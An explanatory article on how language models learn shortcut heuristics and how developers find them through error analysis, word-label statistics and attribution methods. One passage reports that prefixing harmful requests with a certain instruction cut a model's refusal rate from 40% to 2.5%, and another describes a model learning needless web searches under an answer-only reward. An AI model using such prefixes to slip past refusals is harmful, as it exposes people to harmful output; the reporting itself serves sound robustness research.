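# Finding and fixing brittle heuristics in language models: error analysis, rationales, targeted training data and prompt edits

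## What a shortcut heuristic is and why models learn them

A language model is a program that learns from a large collection of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions, sort documents or operate other software. During training, the model learns unwritten rules for reaching an answer. Some are rules of thumb that work on most inputs but fail on others. People who build on these models often have to find and correct such a rule, then work out whether the model has learned the intended rule or only handles the tested cases.

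In February 2026, a question about a car wash made this kind of failure widely known. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post. The user wanted to wash a car, had a car wash 50 metres away, and asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive. All four said to walk. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there.

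Opper, which runs a gateway to many models, repeated the test on 53 of them. Each model had to pick "walk" or "drive" and give a reason, with no other instructions. On a single run, 11 models got it right, according to Wunderlich in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Over ten runs each, five models were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. Some people get it wrong too. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% correctly chose to drive.

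The wrong answers came with much the same reason each time, that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Some of the right answers had no better reasons behind them. Perplexity's Sonar model answered "drive" on the single run, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Over the next ten runs it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has used the right rule.

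The distance is a *cue*, meaning a feature of the input (such as a word, a number or a stated opinion) that can affect the prediction. A *shortcut heuristic* is a rule a model uses to predict from a cue that correlates with the right answer in training but may not in use. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes such rules as simple and non-robust, and reviews cases in which a model picks one up from the worked examples in its prompt, without a change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

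"If it is close, walk" is good advice for most errands, so a model that ignored distance would also answer badly. The mistake in the car wash example is *over-weighting*, which means giving a cue more influence than its association with the answer in real use warrants. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found in controlled tests on open models that the need to bring the car shifts the answer but does not override the influence of distance.

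Models from later in 2026 still had the weakness. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that surround an impossible plan with numbers that prompt a calculation. The plans included carrying water in a slotted spoon and filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the impossibility and declined to carry out the plan in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the 12 did so in fewer than 30%. These rates don't measure how models perform in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that made a strong model fail. When asked about the missing fact without the task around it, the same models could often supply it, so they often had the knowledge but the numbers in the question kept them from using it.

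### Why training rewards the shortcut

In supervised training, a model produces an output for each example, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to move that output closer to the *label*, the answer attached to the example. Any feature that reduces the error gains influence, because the procedure has no information about why a feature goes with a label.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes a dataset of restaurant reviews filtered to keep only positive reviews that mention "ambiance" and negative reviews that do not. On the 4,038 training examples that remain, a model that reads the whole review and a model that only looks for "ambiance" can both be right every time, so the training signal does not separate them. The difference shows only on a further 4,279 reviews that break the pattern. A model trained on the filtered set learns to predict that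 a review is positive whenever the word appears.

Even when the intended rule fits the data equally well, a model may learn the word instead. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) points to a bias of standard training towards simple features, which models also tend to learn early. Reading-comprehension models picked up a shortcut within the first few training steps, and this affected how far they later explored better features. Most of this evidence comes from models with under a billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and Du and colleagues also report that larger versions of the same model relied on such features less. In an experiment reported in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the network learned a shortcut more easily when it predicted the true label more reliably.

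Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it the right text, has the same weakness. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that could search the web or run Python code on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. In one training run, they put a line imitating a web-index label before every factual question. The line didn't indicate whether a search was needed, and the model didn't need it to recognise factual questions, which are easy to tell from maths problems. The model still learned to rely on it. On a separate set of school maths problems, it searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the line and 0.9% without, a difference of 39.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a model trained without the line.

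The reward depended only on the final answer, so a pointless search didn't lower it as long as the model still got the sum right. Accuracy on those problems was 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without, so anyone checking only the answers would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

Yang and colleagues also found cues that did not become shortcuts. Attaching programming-related tags to the maths problems in training produced little or no extra use of Python on factual questions. The model had improved a good deal on the factual task during training but hardly at all on the maths, and they infer that a cue becomes tied to a tool only once the model has learned to use that tool well. When they moved the programming tags to the factual questions, the tags raised needless searches by 3.5 points at most, so the meaning of the cue matters too. Two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule about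 competence, but the result does show that a lopsided dataset is not enough by itself to produce a shortcut.

A dataset can contain cues that nobody put there deliberately. The best-known early evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset for this task. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It found the right label for 67% of the test set, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Workers in a hurry had used "nobody" or "never" to write contradictions and vague words such as "animal" to write implications. One of the strongest models of the time scored 93.4% on the items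 that this classifier could solve and 72.7% on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues noted that deleting the easy items is a poor remedy, because without the contradictions that contain "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in hypotheses written by language models.

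### How much a cue adds to the score

Under some assumptions, the influence of a cue comes down to a single number. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, consider a model that chooses between two labels, 1 and 0. Each text has some content that bears on the label and a cue with value *s*. The formula uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by its complement, so that 50% corresponds to 0 and higher probabilities to positive numbers:

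model's log-odds for label 1 = log-odds from the relevant content + λ(s)

λ(s) = ln [ P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0) ]

The *cue term* λ(s) compares how often the cue value occurs among training examples with label 1 and among those with label 0. It is positive if the value is more common with label 1, negative if it is more common with label 0, and zero if it is equally common with both.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of label 1, given the content and the cue, equal the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that combination is under label 1 than under label 0. If the content and the cue are independent given the label, this ratio is the product of one factor for the content and one for the cue. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The content term includes the prior odds, so "log-odds from the relevant content" means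 the log-odds of label 1 given the content alone.

In a constructed example, a classifier decides whether a news article reports a product recall. Its cue is the word "recall" used as a *headline term*, a prominent word or phrase in a title, headline or opening that a model may weigh more heavily than the rest of the text. In the training data, "recall" appears in the headlines of 80% of the articles that report a product recall and 10% of those that do not. The ratio of these rates is 8, so λ = ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

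An article with "recall" in the headline might have a body that, taken alone, supports a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The headline multiplies those odds by 8, making them 2 to 1, so the classifier gives the article a score of 67%. That score is correct for the training data. But if "recall" appears in 60% of the positives and 30% of the negatives when the classifier is in use, the ratio is only 2, the cue term should be ln 2 = 0.69, and the correct score is 33%.

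Removing the headline's influence would give 20%, which is also wrong, though less so. Of many articles like this one, a third would really report a recall. Under logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for probability estimates, the average loss per article is 0.87 for a score of 67%, 0.69 for 20% and 0.64 for the correct 33%. The headline is still informative in use, but less so than in training. Over-weighting a cue is therefore a different fault from using a worthless one, and it needs a different fix.

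A missing headline term is also a cue value. The term is missing from 20% of the training positives and 90% of the negatives, so λ = ln(0.2/0.9) = −1.50, which lowers the score. In use, the correct value would be ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.56. The table shows three articles.

| Article | Score from the body alone | Score with the training rates | Correct score in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" in headline, weak body | 20% | 67% | 33% |
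| "Recall" in headline, middling body | 40% | 84% | 57% |
| No "recall" in headline, strong body | 80% | 47% | 70% |

If the classifier predicts a recall whenever the score exceeds 50%, over-weighting the headline causes a false alarm on the article with the weak body and a miss on the one with the strong body. Ignoring the headline corrects both errors, but it also changes the prediction for the middling article from yes to no, even though most such articles in deployment do report a recall.

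The best target depends on what is known about the conditions in which the model will be used. Matton and colleagues aim for the score in the last column, which uses the content alone, because they assume that the link between cue and label may change arbitrarily after training. This score is the best predictor among those whose expected error does not depend on that link. Someone who has measured the rates in use, and has reason to think they will hold, can do better by keeping part of the cue.

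The independence assumption can easily fail. Suppose most negative articles with "recall" in the headline are about voters removing a politician from office, and their bodies mention ballots and petitions. Hardly any negative articles that mention faulty brakes will then have "recall" in the headline, so the word is stronger evidence than ln 8 when the body mentions faulty brakes, and no single constant is right for every article. The formula also requires every cue value to occur with both labels. In the filtered restaurant reviews, "ambiance" never occurs with a negative label, so the ratio's denominator is zero and λ has no finite value. Matton and colleagues also assume that the model has learned the training frequencies exactly and that only the link between cue and label differs between training and use. These assumptions are at best approximately true of a real model. The formula is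 still useful for separating the evidence in the content from the influence of the cue, which an accuracy figure combines.

### Cues that are not words

A headline term is easy to see, but other cues are properties of the whole input. Du and colleagues list the answer's position in a passage, the style of the text, and the word overlap between two sentences the model must compare. Matton and colleagues add the order of options in a multiple-choice question and the user's opinion, which lead to rules such as "prefer option A" and "agree with the user".

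Models can also use grammar as a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. Phrasing varies by subject, so a model that has seen one template mostly in questions about countries may treat it as a sign that the answer is a country.

To test this, Shaib and colleagues built a dataset in which they controlled the link between grammar and subject area. They took pairs of related things, such as a city and its country or a book and its author, from a knowledge base derived from Wikipedia, and gave each type of relation its own grammatical template. They kept the wording bland, as in one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the other, so that only the grammar gave a clue to the subject area. They used the resulting 21,606 examples to fine-tune OLMo-2,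 a family of open models, at sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then asked the models for the second member of each pair, using either the template paired with that relation in training or a template from a relation in another subject area.

The instruction-tuned models were right 92% to 94% of the time with the familiar template. Their accuracy fell to between 40% and 51% with the borrowed template, where the largest model did no better than the smallest. The pairs had not changed, so a model that had simply memorised that Paris goes with France should have scored the same with either template.

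Further variations changed the words and kept the grammar. Synonyms, which preserve the meaning, hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy also stayed high, at 90% to 93%, with antonyms, even though they destroyed the stated relation between the two things. Random words of the right part of speech lowered it to between 13% and 24%. Grammar could therefore outweigh a changed meaning as long as the sentence stayed fluent. *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, an MIT News article by Zewe, gives the example for which the study became known. A model might answer "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because it has the same structure as a real question about where Paris is. Such answers do occur, but they were the exception in the controlled experiment, as the low accuracy with random words shows.

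The evidence from models as released is weaker. Shaib and colleagues had models judge the sentiment of tweets, using familiar and unfamiliar templates with synonyms substituted. Accuracy fell from 85% on familiar templates to 48% on unfamiliar ones for OLMo-2-7B, and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o, while Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 33%. They could confirm that the model had trained on these data only for OLMo-2, and they tested no reasoning models. Their method also counts a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and unfamiliar otherwise. Some of the gap would therefore appear in any model that is sensitive to phrasing, whatever the cause.

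Shaib and colleagues also tested whether the templates affect refusals. On its own, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of a sample of 1,000 harmful requests. The rate fell to 2.5% when they put an instruction before each request, taken from a dataset of step-by-step reasoning tasks that contains no refusals. Instructions with the same grammar but different words had smaller effects: the model still refused 36% of the requests with synonyms, 20% with antonyms and 22% with random words. The exact wording must account for a good part of the drop, because the four versions should have worked about equally well if grammar alone were the cue.

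## Collecting errors and grouping them into suspected heuristics

The search for a shortcut heuristic usually starts with running the model on examples with known answers and drawing a random sample of the ones it got wrong. The sample has to be random because the errors people notice first, such as those users complained about, may mostly have one cause.

Some apparent errors have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer and are best set aside first. Many are formatting failures, in which the model answers but the software collecting the answers can't interpret the output. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 texts of election misinformation into six kinds of manipulation. They ran each text six times with each of three prompts and examined the 533 cases in which the combined result was "Inconclusive".

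A prompt with only instructions produced 13 inconclusive results. A prompt with two worked examples per category produced 476, more than half of the 900 texts, and 337 of those (70.8%) were caused by the format. The software required a category, a colon and an explanation, so it rejected "Classification: Conspiracy" even if conspiracy was the right category. Anyone who mistook these failures for misjudgements could have concluded that worked examples confuse the model about manipulation. The 70.8% applies only to inconclusive results, since Madhavan and colleagues did not examine valid but wrong answers.

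An apparent error can also come from a wrong or ambiguous reference answer. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three authors re-examined 127 questions that vision-language models, which take images as well as text, had apparently got wrong. By majority vote, they attributed 20 of these (15.7%) to a bad or ambiguous reference answer. They had oversampled questions with suspect labels, so the share among all errors is probably lower. Language models attributed errors to the reference answer less often, with GPT-5.4 doing so in 2.6% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 10.5%. Leaving this step to a model may therefore keep bad labels in the sample.

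The reader then writes a short note on each remaining error without choosing from a list of categories, a practice social scientists call open coding. A useful note records what was in the input and what the model did with it. For example, "Headline has 'recall', body is about a petition, model predicted product recall" points to a cue, unlike "misunderstood the article". Next, the reader merges notes that seem to describe the same mistake, defines each resulting category and relabels every error using the definitions.

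A second person applies the same definitions without seeing the first person's choices. If the two often disagree, the definitions are too vague for the counts to mean much. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who both say "no" most of the time will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

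Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled records of AI agents at work with 17 error codes. They agreed on 86.8% of 714 decisions, but kappa was only 0.47, which implies that they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. A language model can also label errors. GPT-5.6-sol agreed with these two people about as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.54. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), the labels from the human annotation, GPT-5.2 and Claude all matched for 68.2% of errors.

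### How many errors to read

The last step is to count the errors in each category. skills.sh's *Error Analysis* (2026), a set of instructions for developers, recommends a sample of about 100 traces, which are full records of the model's input, intermediate steps and output. According to the instructions, new kinds of failure stop appearing at roughly that point, though the number depends on how complex the system is.

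If a heuristic causes a share *p* of the errors, a random sample of *n* errors contains none of its cases with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A reader who samples 100 errors therefore has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of missing a heuristic that causes 3% of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the reader needs to read about 3/*p* errors, which is about 30 for a heuristic that causes 10% of errors and 300 for one that causes 1%. Here *n* counts only the errors left after the reader has set aside formatting failures and bad labels.

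A single case rarely suggests a pattern. If a heuristic accounts for 3% of errors, there is a 42% chance that a sample of 100 errors contains fewer than three cases of it. The counts are also imprecise, since 20 cases in 100 are compatible with a true share of about 13% to 29%. A sample of 100 can therefore reveal the common heuristics but can't rank two of similar frequency.

### Comparing errors with correct answers

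A word that is common in the inputs a model gets wrong may be just as common in the inputs it gets right. Suppose a model makes 200 errors in 1,000 predictions, and a certain word occurs in 60% of the inputs it gets wrong. If the word also occurs in 55% of the inputs it gets right, the model is wrong on 21% of the inputs with the word and 18% of those without it, so the word explains very little. If the word occurs in only 20% of the inputs it gets right, the error rates are 43% and 11%, and the word is worth investigating.

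Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures for this:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

Coverage is 60% in both versions of the example because it doesn't count correct answers. The error ratio is 0.27 in the first version and 0.75 in the second. Stringham and colleagues treat a group as a failure pattern if its error ratio is at least 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least a third of the time.

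Both measures require a clear rule for which inputs belong to the group. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) gave experts a description of an error type from a published analysis and asked them to reproduce the group. The experts' groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. The Errudite tool replaces the description with a query, so that "long question" becomes, for example, "question of more than 20 tokens" (words or pieces of words). The query covers the whole dataset, including the correct answers, and anyone can rerun it to get the same group.

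They tried this on BiDAF, an early reading-comprehension model. Four of the ten experts suspected that it answered with the wrong number because other numbers in the passage distracted it. A query that extended the idea to other types of answer, such as people and places, found 192 errors (5.7% of the total) in which BiDAF had picked the wrong item of the right type. But BiDAF gave exactly the right answer to 80% of the questions whose answer was a named entity (such as a person, place or date), and to 79% of those where the passage contained another entity of the same type. The experts who had suspected distraction rejected or revised the idea after making similar comparisons.

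The tool can also rewrite inputs. When Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the wrongly chosen entity with "#" in the 192 passages, BiDAF gave the right answer in 48% of cases and a different wrong answer in 29%. In the other 23% it chose the same stretch of text, now with "#" in it. Distractors therefore contributed to many of these errors, although passages with distractors were hardly more error-prone overall. Such queries need properties that software can detect, unlike "the abstract mentions open-source software only in passing". A language model could label the inputs, but the group would then depend on the accuracy of its labels.

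### A case study: screening papers for reviews

That example comes from a task in which prominent words matter a lot. Researchers writing a systematic review, a survey of all the studies on a question, first use titles and abstracts to decide which papers might qualify. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors models make at this step, using 1,044 papers from six software engineering reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini received each title and abstract with the review's criteria, but no worked examples, and returned a decision with a brief reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also tested on one review.

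Two or more people agreed on the reference decisions for four of the reviews, and the first author alone made them for the other two. Reported kappa between people and models ranged from 0.52 to 0.77. In a review of teaching with generative AI, people included 8 of 100 papers and the models included 23. Kappa can't exceed 0.45 with those counts, but the paper reports 0.71.

Mäntylä and colleagues collected every case in which a model disagreed with the reference decision and open-coded them. One researcher grouped the notes into themes, three others reviewed the themes, and a fifth merged and renamed some of the themes. They settled the assignments by discussion and did not measure agreement, so it is unclear whether a new reader would sort the cases the same way. The table gives their total counts over the six reviews.

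| Category | Meaning | Wrongly excluded | Wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect topic inference | Model assumes a topic or setting that the abstract does not support | 14 | 22 |
| Not main focus | Paper is about a neighbouring topic | 5 | 18 |
| Term boundary | Model reads a key term more broadly or narrowly than the reviewers | 12 | 7 |
| Information omission | Abstract says too little to decide | 10 | 3 |
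| Keyword overweight | Model gives too much weight to the presence of a word | 0 | 8 |
| Human error | Reviewers had missed something | 4 | 1 |
| Criteria combination | Model requires all criteria when one is enough | 4 | 0 |

The "keyword overweight" category covers errors in which a model gives too much weight to a headline term, or to a similar word in the abstract. In the clearest case, from a review of women's participation in open-source software, a model included a paper about participation in the management of type 1 diabetes solely because it mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin. In a review of AI for software testing, a model included a paper on hardware testing, which the criteria explicitly excluded.

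These cases make up only 8 of the 108 disagreements, but that count probably understates how common the heuristic is. Six of the eight come from a review that asked whether a study took place in the software industry, and Gemini took almost any claim of relevance to industry as a yes. In the other reviews, one model's vote was enough to include a paper. Under that rule, the models would have included 228 papers in this review, at least 195 of them wrongly, while the human judge included 33. To keep the number of cases manageable, Mäntylä and colleagues instead required all three models to agree, which cut the total to 43 and removed most of the errors before anyone coded them.

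The same heuristic may also cause errors in other categories, because the categories describe the mistakes rather than their causes. In a review of time pressure in software engineering, GPT included several papers that mentioned time pressure only as motivation, an error categorized as "not main focus". Models also excluded relevant papers on open-source communities because of "information omission", where the abstracts did not use the words "contribution" or "participation". A model that mainly looks for keywords would make both mistakes. The second resembles the product-recall example, in which a missing headline term lowered the score.

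### Grouping errors automatically

Reading errors by hand is slow, so several methods use a language model instead. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) has the model look at one failure at a time, with the input, the reference answer and the faulty output, and name the most important issue. The model then goes through its descriptions and adds each to an existing category or creates a new one.

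They tested this on 297 failures from 12 datasets, which they had explained and grouped by hand. GPT-4o's explanations matched theirs in 66.3% of cases, from 94% on a dataset of pizza orders to 19% on questions from lifestyle forums. Some of the mismatches would hinder a search for heuristics. For example, when a question was ambiguous and both answers were acceptable, GPT-4o's explanation was only that the output lacked the expected term, which restates the failure without explaining it.

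The grouping was less successful. Chirkova and colleagues measured it with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for identical ones. GPT-4o's groups scored 0.14 against the annotator's on the real failures. On synthetic data made by rewording a fixed list of issues, they scored 0.73. The method can therefore recover known groups when each description names the issue clearly, which real descriptions often don't. Subjectivity may also explain part of the gap, since two people might group the same failures differently.

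Stringham and colleagues tested more directly whether four methods could recover known error patterns. They used datasets that labelled each question with its school subject or mathematical skill, and treated labels with an error ratio of at least 0.5 as the known patterns. In a set of 4,900 maths problems, for example, five skills met this threshold for GPT-3.5 Turbo and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Each method produced descriptions of the error patterns, and a scoring model rated the best match for each known pattern from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

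| Method | What it does | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Gives GPT-4o all the errors and asks what they share | 3.6 |
| Mapper Graphs | Groups errors by the similarity of their text, merging neighbouring groups | 3.2 |
| D5 | Gives GPT-4o the errors and the correct answers and asks how they differ | 3.0 |
| IntegrAI | Groups by similarity, then refines each description with counterexamples | 2.9 |

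These are simple averages over seven combinations of model and dataset (six for Mapper Graphs). Stringham and colleagues checked descriptions manually and found that those with a score of 4 were generally detailed enough to use, while those with a 3 often left out something important. The test measures only whether a method finds the known patterns and does not penalize it for also reporting false ones. Comparing errors with correct answers helps prevent such false reports, so D5's low score does not refute the advice to look at correct answers. The known patterns are also topics, such as a type of equation, whereas a heuristic such as "trust the headline" can cause errors in any topic and may be harder to find.

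Instead of sorting existing errors, a program can search for new ones. ProbeLLM, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe, starts from benchmark questions and has a language model write new ones, with web search and Python to establish the answers. It alternates between a broad search, which looks for topics it has not yet covered, and a local search, which makes small changes to an earlier question. To choose which earlier question to build on, it calculates a score for each:

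score = failures / tries + β √( ln(tries at the parent question) / tries )

"Tries" are the new questions already built on this one, and "failures" are the tries that the tested model got wrong. The second term favours questions with few tries, and β sets its weight. ProbeLLM then groups failures by how similar both their questions and their errors are. A language model describes each group using a few typical failures and some borderline ones, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right.

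For Llama 3.1 8B, this produced 19 groups, compared with 4 from failures on the existing benchmarks, and 37% of the failures fitted no group. Five annotators looked at sets of five failures, four from one group and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time. They rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. Retraining on the failures reduced errors on similar questions. These results show that the groups are coherent, but not that the method can recover a pattern known in advance. A group can also be coherent because its questions share a topic, as with one that Huang and colleagues highlight for GPT-5.2, which consists of questions on a specialised subject in spectroscopy. Because the search seeks out failures, its error rates can't show how often a problem occurs in normal use.

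Any method that considers many candidate patterns will find some that arise by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) presents a procedure that checks candidates against decoys and on held-out examples. On samples from two public benchmarks, the existing tool SliceLine reported groups with high error rates, while the procedure confirmed none of the candidates it tested. But in simulations with one real pattern, the procedure rarely confirmed it when errors were 5 to 15 percentage points more likely in the affected group, so a pattern that fails the check may still be real.

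### Starting from the training data

Errors reveal a heuristic only where it fails. If the test examples come from the same source as the training data, a shortcut may give the right answer for nearly all of them, as "ambiance" did in the filtered restaurant reviews. In that case it is more useful to search the training data for words that are tied to a label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test for a proportion:

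z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word carried no information about the label. With two equally common labels, p₀ is 1/2.

In the product-recall example, "recall" would appear in the headlines of 800 of 1,000 positive articles and 100 of 1,000 negative ones. That gives n = 900 and p̂ = 800/900 ≈ 0.889, so z = 0.389/0.0167 ≈ 23. To avoid flagging words by chance, Gardner and colleagues divided a significance level of 0.01 by the number of words tested. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, the inference dataset with the giveaway word "nobody", the threshold is about z = 5.

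Unlike a ranking by strength of association, the test accounts for how often a word occurs. SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. A word that has one label 44% of the time gets z = 6.8 if it occurs 900 times but only 2.1 if it occurs 90 times. A word that occurs 30,000 times passes the threshold at just 35%. Gardner and colleagues found many more suspect words in SNLI than earlier work had, including everyday ones such as "for", "to" and "there".

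Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove these links. Suppose the people who write the examples discard a share *r* of the examples that contain a certain word and have label 0, and keep all the examples with that word and label 1. If the labels were balanced to begin with, the share of label 1 among the remaining examples with the word is 1/(2 − *r*). For *r* = 0.2 this is 56% whatever the size of the dataset, though the imbalance is easier to detect in a larger one.

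Models do pick up these links. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single-word inputs. For each label, the average probability the model gave that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher on the 50 words with the highest z than on the 50 with the lowest. The difference was only 2 points for a model trained on a much smaller dataset. Single words are unnatural inputs, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

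A high z does not show that a link is spurious. Gardner and colleagues assume that every link between a single word and a label is spurious in a language-understanding task, because a competent reader would not judge a film review by the word "amazing" alone. They accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews. In the product-recall example, the rates in actual use (60% and 30%) would still give z = 10, even though the headline is real evidence at those rates. The drop in p̂ from 89% in the training data to 67% in use is the sign of over-weighting, and measuring it requires labelled examples from both.

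## Using rationales to locate the cue

Word counts can show that a cue is common among a model's errors or that it goes with a label in the training data, but not that it drove a particular prediction. For that, people often use a *rationale*, which is anything offered as the reason for a prediction. It can be a set of highlighted words, an explanation that the model writes on request, or a reasoning trace, the working that many current models write before they answer. A rationale is *faithful* if it reports what drove the prediction. One that sounds right but isn't faithful can lead people to the wrong cue.

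### Scoring the words in an input

Attribution methods give each word a score for its influence on the prediction. The simplest, leave-one-out, deletes one word, runs the model again and records how far the log-odds move:

attribution of a word = log-odds with the word − log-odds without it

In the product-recall example, one article has "recall" in its headline and a body that supports a probability of only 20%. The classifier gives it a score of 67%, or log-odds of 0.69. Without "recall" in the headline, the score falls to 5%, or −2.89, so the word's attribution is 3.58. Suppose the body also contains the word "petition" and would support a probability of 50% without it. Deleting "petition" then raises the score to 89%, so its attribution is −1.39, while a word that doesn't affect the score has an attribution of zero.

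The attribution of "recall" is larger than its cue term, ln 8 = 2.08, because the attribution is the difference between that term and the cue term of a headline without "recall", −1.50. Replacing the word with a neutral placeholder would give an attribution of 2.08, but only if the model has learned to treat the placeholder as uninformative.

Repetition has the opposite effect. If the classifier checks for "recall" in the headline or the first sentence, and both contain it, deleting either occurrence leaves the score at 67%. Each occurrence therefore gets an attribution of zero, even though together they decide the prediction.

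You can't tell from an attribution alone, even an accurate one, how much of a cue's weight is justified. At the rates that hold in use, the word "recall" in a headline should move the log-odds by ln 3.5 = 1.25, not 3.58.

Other methods make different trade-offs between accuracy and computation. LIME deletes random sets of words, often thousands of times, and fits a simple model that predicts the score from the words that remain. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank input, moves in small steps towards the real one, and adds up how sensitive the score is to each word along the way. Attention scores need the least extra computation because the model already produces them. They show how much weight the model gives each word when building its representation of the text, but a word can have a high weight and little effect on the answer.

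### Pooling scores into a list of suspects

A word highlighted in one article may be a fluke, so Wang, Sridhar and colleagues pooled attention scores over whole datasets in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021). They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. For each review, they multiplied the attention on each word by the model's confidence in its prediction, then averaged the results for each word across reviews. Rare words can reach a high average by chance, so the researchers subtracted a penalty that shrinks as a word becomes more common.

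The resulting list mixes shortcuts with words that ought to matter, such as "terrific". To separate them, Wang and colleagues compared each word's importance in two datasets. "Great" matters in reviews of any kind, whereas a shortcut like "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. Some legitimate words also matter in only one kind of review, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews, so the researchers also replaced each remaining word with synonyms and kept the words for which this changed the model's accuracy most. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the model's prediction from negative to positive.

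Three annotators then looked at sentences containing each word and judged whether the word determined the sentiment. The table shows what share of the top 50 words counted as shortcuts after each step.

| Dataset | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After trying synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

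One of the confirmed words from Yelp is "ambiance", which also predicted the label in the filtered restaurant reviews. However, the annotators judged only whether a word should matter and could not tell whether the model relied on it. A second test, which comes closer to answering that question, used biographies of surgeons and physicians from a dataset that leaves out most female surgeons and male physicians, so that gendered words predict the profession. Of 12 such words, six were in the top ten on the list and nine were in the top 50.

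In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) raised two objections to this approach. It doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does, and it discards words such as "good" that matter everywhere, although a model that relies on "good" alone will misread "not good". Their method ranks the words in an input by Integrated Gradients and masks them one at a time, starting with the least important, until the prediction changes. The words still unmasked just before the change are the trigger. In one example, the trigger for a negative prediction was "don't" and "like".

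They then tested each trigger on data like the training data and on data from another source. A trigger counts as a shortcut if the model is usually right when it follows the trigger in familiar data, still follows it in most of the new data, and performs worse on new inputs that contain it. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of a label's predictions that are right with the share of its cases that the model finds. The table shows some results for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The first three rows come from natural language inference and the last from sentiment analysis.

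| Trigger | Prediction | Correct in familiar data | How often the model follows it in new data | F1 compared with all new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | Contradiction | 99.3% | 80.3% | −9.0 points |
| "not" | Contradiction | 94.5% | 55.0% | −55.6 points |
| "soon" | Neutral | 100% | 64.1% | −6.5 points |
| "worst" | Negative | 81.7% | 97.5% | −25.4 points |

Researchers already knew about "never" from SNLI, but "soon" was new. Ordinary sentiment words such as "worst" belong on the list because many neutral reviews in the new data contained both praise and complaints, and the model seemed to rely on one and ignore the other.

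A lower F1 doesn't prove that the trigger caused the errors, since inputs that contain a certain word may be harder for other reasons. Haraguchi and colleagues had no independent record of what the model relied on, and acknowledge that they could not validate the shortcuts they found. Their method finds only words and combinations of words, so it would miss a cue such as the overlap between two sentences.

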